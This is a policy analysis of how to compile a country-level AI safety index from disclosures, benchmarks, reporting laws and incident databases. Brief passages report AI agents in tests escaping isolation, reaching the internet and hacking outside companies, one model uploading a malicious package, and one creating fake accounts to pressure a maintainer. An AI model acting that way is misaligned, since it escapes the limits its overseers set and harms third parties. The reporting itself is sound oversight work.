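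Compilers also miss published results. Stanford's table has no safety results for Grok 4.1, but the Future of Life Institute found results in the published model card for Cybench and WMDP, two of the benchmarks on the list. Adding them would hardly change the overall picture, but it would move xAI from zero to second place, which is a good argument for letting companies check their entries before publication.

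Some safety topics suit a common benchmark better than others. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure designed for hiring may make no sense in a clinic, whereas refusing dangerous requests and resisting attempts to break safeguards mean much the same thing for any general-purpose model. An indicator of benchmark reporting should probably cover only topics that have a similar meaning across models, with a list of accepted tests that the compilers update every year.

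### Asking companies directly

A questionnaire can collect information on practices that companies don't usually publish. In April 2026 the institute emailed its nine companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing and the rest about outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, so the experts relied on survey answers and related documents for Google DeepMind and Meta.

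The institute added questions about ties, including payment, between companies and the outsiders who test their models. These questions are useful because the third party that tests a model could be anyone from an unpaid academic to a contractor who depends on the developer for work. The institute also learned that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use.

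Low response rates are the main weakness. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had answers from three of seven companies: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that five of eight answered for the December edition. In 2026, five of nine answered, and xAI was not among them for the first time since the first edition.

The top four companies in 2026 all answered the survey, and none of the bottom four did. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. Companies with good practices also have more reason to answer, and their answers give the experts more to credit. Z.ai, however, answered and still finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. The institute can't verify the answers independently and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

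Surveys of ordinary businesses get more responses, but they measure how those businesses manage AI rather than what developers do. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the survey that Stanford HAI uses for its figures on responsible AI in business. Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. It rated each organisation on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 out of 4 in strategy, governance or agent control.

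The survey's best idea is to ask separately which risks an organisation considers relevant and which it is actively reducing. In Stanford HAI's breakdown, 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems relevant, and 29% were actively reducing that risk. A survey of governments or developers could ask the same two questions, since respondents would find it harder to give flattering answers to both without noticing the gap between the risks they recognise and those they are reducing.

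For a country index, however, the sample is too small and leaves out China. Five hundred organisations spread evenly over 50 countries would be ten per country. Nobody in China took part, although China has three of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. An index that gave China the "Asia-Pacific" average of 2.5, the highest of any region, would be using a figure that includes no Chinese companies. McKinsey labels the latest results 2026 and Stanford HAI labels them 2025, so someone compiling an index could enter the same survey twice by mistake.

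### Tests run by outsiders

Outsiders can test any model they have access to, even if its developer doesn't respond to questions. The AI Safety Index already uses several public benchmarks in its Current Harms domain, but such tests quickly become less useful for ranking. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on one of them, Stanford's HELM Safety, and differences that small shouldn't change a country's rank.

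Some tests spread the models out much more. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on subjects from law to software engineering. It penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so a model that doesn't know does best to admit it. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates, which measure how prone a model is to give false answers, for 26 models. They run from 22% to 94% and include these:

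| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 Beta | xAI | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 92% |

None of these figures depends on what a company discloses. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, but Artificial Analysis could still measure its model, which had the lowest rate of all 26. The order is also very different from the institute's, where xAI failed and OpenAI came second. A company with a poor grade can therefore have a model that does well on a particular measure, though one test of factual reliability is no reason to overturn a grade based on 37 indicators.

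Google's two results are the hardest to combine into a single score for an index. One of its models has a rate of 50% and another 92%, so Google's score depends mostly on which model the compiler picks. Using the most capable model would be simple, but cheaper models may have more users. A compiler could report the worst result alongside the best, or weight models by use if companies published usage figures.

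The tests also can't show how a developer works. A low hallucination rate might come from careful training, a model with more knowledge, or questions that happen to suit it. A high rate doesn't reveal whether the developer knew about the problem and released the model anyway, or never looked. These tests measure outcomes, so filing them under "testing before release" misclassifies them. Hallucination is also only one kind of bad behaviour, and a model that never hallucinates could still help someone make a weapon.

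### What an empty cell can mean

If an index records whether each developer has tested its leading model for dangerous capabilities, an empty cell could mean that the company did not test, that it tested but did not publish the results, or that the question does not apply. The Future of Life Institute's notes on the nine companies include examples that look the same in a spreadsheet but need different treatment.

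Z.ai's entry for biological and chemical weapons has no test details, but according to the notes, the company released the same version it had evaluated. It tested without publishing, so it deserves some credit for testing and none for disclosure. The index can only score it this way if it has separate indicators for the two.

DeepSeek's entry reads "Not Mentioned", which doesn't show whether the company ran tests, so the accurate value for an index is "unknown". Chinese law requires a security assessment before release, so a regulator may well hold unpublished results. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, so an assessment on file wouldn't show that DeepSeek had tested for them.

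Anthropic's entry for cyberattacks includes the words "not applicable" in reference to a decision on cyber risk under its safety framework, but it also lists several hacking tests and an attack simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute. If a compiler had asked only for that decision, the cell would be empty even though the company had tested extensively.

How an index treats missing information has large effects when a country has few developers. Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai said it tested for biological and chemical risks but gave no details, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no tests. The share of Chinese developers that test is 33% if the index counts silence as a no, 100% if it leaves out the silent companies, and 0% if it counts only published results.

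Experts also disagree on how to interpret a company's silence. When the institute's panel assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation. All three companies got an F for governance. To keep information that a single grade would lose, a compiler can at least record for each cell whether the company published results, said it had tested, said it had not, left no evidence, or was outside the scope of the question, along with the date and the documents searched.

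## Using disclosures that the law requires

A developer's silence is easier to interpret if the law required it to disclose something. Several governments now have disclosure laws, which together will produce far more paperwork on AI safety than voluntary reporting has. Much of it will be confidential, so an index compiler needs to know which documents the public can see as well as which ones developers must file.

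### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

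Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. They must review it every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This is useful for an index because it produces dated versions with reasons for the changes.

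Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers with less revenue only have to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so their reports may contain nothing about testing.

The confidential filings go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but a California Legislature analysis records an amendment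 that made the summaries confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a secure portal for both kinds of filing, and the law exempts both from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated data on incidents.

New York and Illinois largely copied this model. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the framework and transparency report that New York requires as identical to California's. The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main differences are these:

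| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Public list of large developers that have filed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| First aggregated incident report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
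| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's list should be the first of the two to contain any names. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration on 10 November 2026 and that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to complete it. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later and was still hiring for it. An index could record the unit as early evidence that the law is being implemented, and later add any lawsuits the unit brings, which would normally be public.

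Illinois's audits are the most interesting addition for an index, because audits were among the most relevant candidates but had some of the worst data. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see the unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so compilers would have much less to copy from PDFs.

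The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. An audit can find full compliance even if the model is dangerous in a way the framework does not cover.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold than the American laws but makes less information public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them starting a year later. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of the model's training data, which is of little use as a safety indicator.

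The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the providers.

Providers can follow a code of practice to meet these duties or show compliance in some other way. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to the law firm BCLP, the report includes details of how the company identified and analysed systemic risks. These reports would be more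 informative for compilers than almost any other source in this section, but compilers can't get them. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies are expected to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material.

The public can see who has signed, for example from the European Commission's published list of members of a taskforce of signatories. But whether a company signed is a poor guide to its conduct. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Mistral signed all of it. A year later, Meta got a better overall grade from the Future of Life Institute than xAI or Mistral. Meta's refusal also doesn't exempt it from the Act, so an index that marked it as unregulated would be wrong.

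Mistral also shows how confidentiality can distort an indicator. The institute found no published safety framework from the company, but a signatory with a systemic-risk model must give one to the AI Office. If Mistral has done so, its entry under France would be "no framework" in an index based on public documents but "yes" in one compiled by the Commission.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. With a complete list, compilers could calculate the share of these models whose developers have published test results.

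### China's filing lists

Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator publishes the name of each service that has completed the process, along with the company, its location and the filing date. It counted 302 services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

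The assessments themselves are not public, but a Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, gives an idea of what they involve. Among other tests, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Some of these are safety risks in the sense used here, while others are about political control.

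The number of filings is official, public and easy to update, but it mostly measures how many AI products companies launch in China. The lists contain only successful filings, so nobody outside the regulator can work out how many services failed or what they had to change. A company with five chatbots may also appear five times. The 15% rise from 302 to 346 filings in three months is therefore not evidence that Chinese AI became safer, but an index could reasonably use the lists as evidence that the government applies its rule.

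### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries took a voluntary approach through the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, turns the code's 11 actions into standard questions about topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name and lets visitors browse them by country.

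The OECD announced the first batch of reports, from 19 organisations, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the full first round produced 25. Most of the organisations that initially pledged to take part were Japanese or American. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six American ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). It names no Chinese or French companies, although four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index are Chinese or French.

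A count of reports per country would therefore favour Japan, which has none of those nine companies. This may be fair if the indicator measures willingness to report, since the framework is open to companies that use AI as well as those that build it, but it would be misleading under the heading "frontier safety". A compiler could avoid this by classifying each organisation by what it does before counting.

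The reports also need a date, because the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and invites organisations to update their answers every year. Organisations had to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in the next review (OECD, 2026).

### What an index can compute from each regime

For each regime, the table gives one indicator that a compiler could calculate from public documents and one that is out of reach.

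| Regime | Possible from public documents | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| California | Share of large developers' new frontier models that outsiders helped to assess | Critical safety incidents per developer |
| New York | Number of large developers that have registered | Average delay between an incident and its report |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Share of audits that found substantial compliance | Number of problems hidden by redactions |
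| European Union | Share of leading developers that signed the safety chapter | Share of Model Reports that the AI Office found adequate |
| China | Services that completed a filing each year | Average score in the security assessments |
| Hiroshima process | Share of leading developers with a report less than a year old | Share of answers that are true |

In the first five rows, the missing data is confidential and would mostly be more useful than the public data. For the Hiroshima process, the OECD publishes the responses in full, but readers have no easy way to check them.

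California's incident figures will probably attract the most attention, since they come first. They will be hard to use in a country index because the anonymised report won't show which developer had an incident or where that developer is based. A total of zero could mean that no serious incident happened, that developers failed to notice or report one, or that the definition excluded what happened.

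### Will mandatory reporting solve the data problem?

Legally required disclosures should help index compilers assess the largest developers. The three states require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, so a compiler can write one set of questions and apply it to every large developer. The disclosures should also be more reliable than survey answers, because a company that makes a materially false statement about its safety framework risks a penalty.

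Disclosures that the law requires won't be fully comparable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and may redact trade secrets or details that could threaten security.

The thresholds also leave gaps. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below the American ones. Training methods are improving, so a future model might be dangerous even if it is trained with fewer operations than the thresholds. California's legislators recognised that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

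Outsiders often can't tell which developers are above the thresholds, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used and private companies don't have to publish their revenue. A company missing from New York's list may be below one of the thresholds, may not operate in the state, or may be breaking the law. The indicator would be "not applicable" in the first two cases and a failure in the third, but outsiders can't tell from the list which case applies.

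Then there are the definitions. The three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

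These exclude many events that most people would call serious. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI would have had to report the event only if the agents had deceived it and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could probably dispute both conditions.

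The EU's code is broader here because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as serious incidents. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may exclude internal models. AI agents could therefore break into another company's systems without triggering a mandatory report in any of these places. OpenAI wrote about this incident publicly anyway. Because the definitions differ, it would make little sense to add Californian and European incident totals together, and even less to compare them.

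Most countries have no such law and so generate no filings. The filings that do exist are hard to assign to countries. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a Chinese or French company could appear on its list. Counting filings by where they were received would credit that company's filings to the United States. EU filings go to Brussels, which gives no separate figure for France. The three American laws are state laws, so an indicator for "national frontier safety law" would give the United States a zero even though it has some of the most detailed rules in the world.

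### Separating the duty from the practice

When the law requires disclosure, an index can easily count compliance as good practice. Suppose an index records the share of a country's large developers that have published a safety framework, and the share rises from 60% (three of five) in 2025 to 100% in 2027. The developers may have become more careful, or the remaining two may have written a document to avoid a fine.

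Compliance can also be misleading. All three state laws penalise large developers that break their own frameworks, and a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. If one company promises to stop a release when a model passes a measurable threshold, and another promises to "take appropriate steps", the second is more likely to get a clean audit in Illinois. An index that used only the audit result would reward the second company for promising less. It would be better to score the framework's content first, then use the audit to judge whether the company followed it.

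The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a law as evidence of bad practice. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and no law requires companies to report to the OECD. A country whose developers voluntarily publish detailed test results could have safer practices than one where the law forces reluctant developers to publish the minimum. The law still matters because voluntary disclosure can stop at any time, but it belongs in a separate indicator on government commitments.

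An index compiler could add two fields to each observation about a developer, recording whether a disclosure duty applied on that date and whether the developer disclosed more than the duty required. A blank entry is fairly strong evidence of a problem if the law clearly required a public document, weak evidence if no duty applied, and no evidence if the filing was confidential.

Regulators could fill some of these blanks without revealing anything sensitive. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help officials but not the public. New York's new office has the power to consider extra publication requirements. It could start with a yearly table showing whether each registered developer had submitted its internal-risk summaries on time. The table would not show what the summaries contained, but it would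 give index compilers evidence of implementation for each named developer, directly from the regulator.

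## Counting AI incidents

Until regulators publish incident figures, anyone counting AI incidents has to rely mostly on the news. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, although some databases also count near misses. The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index uses both. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, while the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 in a single month, January 2026.

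### How an event enters each database

An event enters the AI Incident Database when someone submits a report about it, usually a news article. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people read.

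A human editor then decides whether the story qualifies. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped cause the harm, meaning the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. General warnings and laboratory demonstrations usually don't qualify, but editors can file them separately as "issues".

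Finally, the editor looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new article to it as another report, even if the article covers a lawsuit filed a year later. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), so counting reports instead of incidents would more than quadruple the total.

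The OECD's monitor has no human editor at these stages. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that has run daily since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry scans over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event", and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. A small language model filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) or unrelated.
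3. The models label each article in the event separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar existing records, and a model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The monitor processes about 1,000 events a day. The OECD puts the daily output at around 10 incidents or hazards in one place and 30 in another. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. After that, an article about the same event is likely to become a separate record.

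### Why one source has 233 incidents and the other 7,979

The *Global Index for AI Safety* took its incident data from the OECD's monitor and reported 7,979 incidents for 2024, even though its data stopped in October. That is 34 times the AI Incident Database's figure for the whole year.

Different definitions explain only a small part of this gap. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and the OECD's hazards include many that the AI Incident Database would leave out. In spring 2026, hazards made up 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 records, or 37%. If the share was similar in the 2024 data, removing them would leave about 5,000 incidents, still more than 20 times 233. The index's own filter doesn't explain the gap either, since it classed 5,672 of the 7,979 records as directly related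 to safety or security.

A change of method explains more. The figure of 7,979 dates from before November 2024, while the OECD was still using older machine-learning techniques to find incidents. The OECD has since been relabelling its old records with the new method. Stanford HAI's chart of the monitor's data, which counts incidents but not hazards, peaks at 435 a month in January 2026. No month in 2024 can be higher than that on the chart, so the ten months to October 2024 can't total more than 4,350. That is at least 45% below 7,979, either because of the relabelling or because the chart leaves out hazards. The real drop is probably larger, because the monthly counts were rising towards the peak.

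Another figure suggests that the 7,979 was inflated. OwnYourAI's *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, a vendor's summary of an academic study, mentions 3,494 OECD records from January 2014 to October 2024. The researchers may have used a filtered set, so this is weaker evidence than the chart.

Duplicates probably explain much of what remains. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. For 2025, they found 77 matching records in the OECD's monitor, but only three cases were left after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching records for the same year, six of which were individual cases.

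Dividing all the OECD's figures by 26 would be rash, because suicides that lead to lawsuits stay in the news for unusually long. But a smaller factor would be enough to explain the gap that remains under the current method. The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, or about 3,900 a year, which is 11 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. If each real event produced 11 records on average, duplicates alone could account for the difference. The monitor also covers news in many languages, so some of its extra records must be real events that the AI Incident Database missed. Nobody seems to have matched the two collections record by record, which would show how many.

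News about AI grew enormously between 2022 and 2024, so the trend in incidents needs the same caution as the total. The *Global Index for AI Safety* found that incidents had increased 21.8 times over that period and concluded that the global safety environment was becoming "increasingly severe". The OECD describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as an "automated media discourse monitor" and notes on its front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares topics by their share of coverage, which is a more sensible use of this data than treating raw totals as a measure of danger.

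Both databases are incomplete, even though they overcount some events. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations with Americans about suicide or self-harm. The estimate is rough, but hardly any of those conversations could have reached a newspaper.

### What a country's count depends on

A country's total is the product of three things:

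$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{use of AI} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harm recorded}$$

A safety index needs the middle term. The other two vary so much between countries that they can easily swamp it.

The share of harm that gets recorded depends on whether journalists are free to report it, whether courts and companies disclose it, and whether any database maintainer can read the language of the reports. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and warn that a lack of records is not evidence that no incidents occurred.

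One person's decision to search for incidents can also change a country's total. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of manipulated election videos prompted a search through older local coverage. The incidents were worth recording, but they don't show that AI is unusually dangerous in Kosovo, because other small countries may have just as many incidents that nobody has looked for.

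The OECD's monitor can list a hazard for a country because an official body there warned about AI. In early December 2026, it listed one for Denmark because the central bank had warned about AI-driven cyber risks, and another for Switzerland because the financial regulator had done the same. It also listed one for Greece after the prime minister warned students about deepfakes. An index that subtracted points for every record would penalise these countries for their officials' caution.

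Incident counts also depend on how much people use AI. If two countries use the same chatbot and one has ten times as many users, it should have roughly ten times as many incidents, even if each user faces no greater risk.

The compiler also has to choose whether to assign an incident to the country where the harm occurred or to the developer's country. For example, the AI Incident Database includes a case in which ChatGPT was reportedly used to plan a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, which could count against either Finland or the United States. The OECD's monitor records where an event occurred, while the AI Incident Database has a field for the developer. That field is often uninformative for scams, because the victim rarely knows which company's model produced the fake voice or video, and editors are told not to guess. A count by developer would therefore mostly include incidents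 involving companies well known enough for journalists to name.

### Two remedies, tested on an invented example

Suppose Country X has a free press and an active regulator, while Country Y has neither. Y has three times as many harmful events as X and half as many AI users.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 20 million | 10 million |
| Actual harmful events | 200, including 10 serious | 600, including 60 serious |
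| Recorded events | 100, including 9 serious | 30, including 15 serious |
| Actual events per million users | 10 | 60 |
| Recorded events per million users | 5 | 3 |
| Recorded events per million users, with serious ones counted ten times | 9.1 | 16.5 |

Judged by raw incident counts, X looks more than three times as dangerous as Y. Dividing the counts by the number of users narrows the gap, but X still looks more dangerous, although Y is. The division removes the first term of the formula, the number of users, but doesn't correct for the share of incidents recorded, which is 50% in X and 5% in Y.

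Adding severity weights puts the countries in the right order, because serious events are harder to hide. But this depends on how many of Y's 30 recorded events were serious. If only six had been, its weighted rate would have been 8.4 and X would have looked worse again. A compiler with real data sees only the recorded events, and so can't tell whether the weighted order is right.

Calculating per-user rates requires knowing how many people use each kind of system in each country, which companies rarely publish. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine OpenAI's figures with web traffic estimates and assume that other companies' users behaved like ChatGPT's. They concluded that harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million between 2024 and 2025, while relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The chatbots had therefore become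 safer per conversation even though total harm had grown. A raw count of harmful responses would have hidden this improvement. But the result covers one kind of harm in one country with unusually good data, and it still received only 59% weight in their model. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they decided that the data couldn't support a conclusion.

Weighting incidents by severity requires rating thousands of them consistently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models for this and warns that their ratings can cluster in a narrow part of the scale. If nearly every incident gets a three or a four out of five, the weights will hardly change the ranking.

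Weighting incidents by the number of people harmed can let a few records dominate the total. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each matching record in the AI Incident Database, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these conversations came from two records, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A single record can also cover many separate acts. Time cites an estimate that xAI's Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and the database's editors are told not to create a record for every image.

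Comparing each country only with its own past would cancel out biases that stay constant, but the biases in incident counts change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, notes that media attention increases reporting just as usage grows, and that journalists may later lose interest as AI becomes routine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for this with Google search data and a model of reporting delays. These corrections are worth trying within one well-covered country, but they can't recover events that nobody reported.

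### Failures that only a developer or tester can reveal

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents that journalists would have struggled to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

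The companies whose systems were entered might have noticed an intrusion. But they probably couldn't have known that the intruder was an AI model in a test that had gone wrong, because the logs showing this belonged to whoever was running the test. These events would have added nothing to any country's total until they were disclosed, and they now count as American incidents in any index that assigns incidents to the developer's country.

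If a developer in another country ran similar tests, had similar accidents and told nobody, no incidents would count against its country. An index that deducts points for incidents, as the *Global Index for AI Safety* does, would favor that country over one whose developer disclosed its accidents. This would give companies a reason to keep quiet, though the effect on any one company may be small, since few executives worry about their country's rank in an index.

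Testers can also reveal incidents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes one of the institute's own tests, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The tester was British, the developer was American, and the maintainer could have lived anywhere. An index that assigned incidents to the country where the test took place would unfairly count this one against Britain, whose institute found the problem and published it.

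Even with full disclosure, it isn't obvious how many incidents to count. Google's model entered three companies' systems, which could be one incident or three. Atherton and McGregor allow a record for a whole campaign alongside records for individual events within it, so the same database could include both counts. The OECD's monitor could produce many more, because it groups articles within a four-day window and coverage of the disclosures continued for weeks.

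A roundup of incidents can also omit events that happen close to its cutoff date. Atherton writes that several notable developments involving AI agents in late July missed the cutoff for the May to July roundup. A compiler who relied on that roundup would miss them, however much the developers had disclosed.

### Scoring the reporting system instead

An index could instead ask whether a country has a working system for reporting AI incidents. This measures something a government does, so it can apply to a country with no AI developers, and a country doesn't lose points when its system finds a problem. In the invented example, Country X would get credit for the reporting system that made it look dangerous. Such systems may also improve safety. Mengesha and colleagues point to aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, where systematic monitoring of incidents has led to improvements.

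Several existing documents could help a compiler decide what counts as a system. The OECD has developed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws. CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists what a collection needs to function, including clear goals, enough resources and people with defined responsibilities. A country score could be based on questions such as these:

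- Does a named public body have the authority and staff to receive reports of AI incidents?
- Can victims, employees and outside researchers submit reports, as well as companies?
- Do the rules cover near misses and harms well below the scale of a catastrophe?
- Has the body published figures or findings in the past year?
- Can it show that a report led to an investigation, a correction or a warning to others?

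The last two questions matter most, because a government can set up a web form for incident reports and never read them. They should be kept separate from the rest, as the European Union shows. Mengesha and colleagues point out that incident reports under the AI Act go to different authorities depending on the kind of system, and that these authorities have no mandate to combine or publish them. The EU would therefore score well on having a reporting duty but might score badly on publication, at least at first.

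Coverage is a more awkward problem, because AI-specific reporting duties are still mostly limited to the EU and three American states. If the indicator counted only those duties, most countries would get zero and all 27 EU members would get nearly the same score. Including regulators that already collect reports on AI in their own sector would help. Mengesha and colleagues consider crash filings for self-driving cars, for example, to be among the most authoritative sources. A transport or medical regulator that records whether AI was involved in an accident is already tracking some AI incidents, even if no law uses that term.

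The indicator would also need a check that each country's system works in practice. The index's compilers could take a few well-publicised incidents in each country and ask the responsible body whether it had recorded them and what it did next. Where the records are confidential, a yes-or-no answer would be enough. This would be slow across a hundred countries, and governments with something to hide might not reply, but it would test each system on incidents known to have happened.

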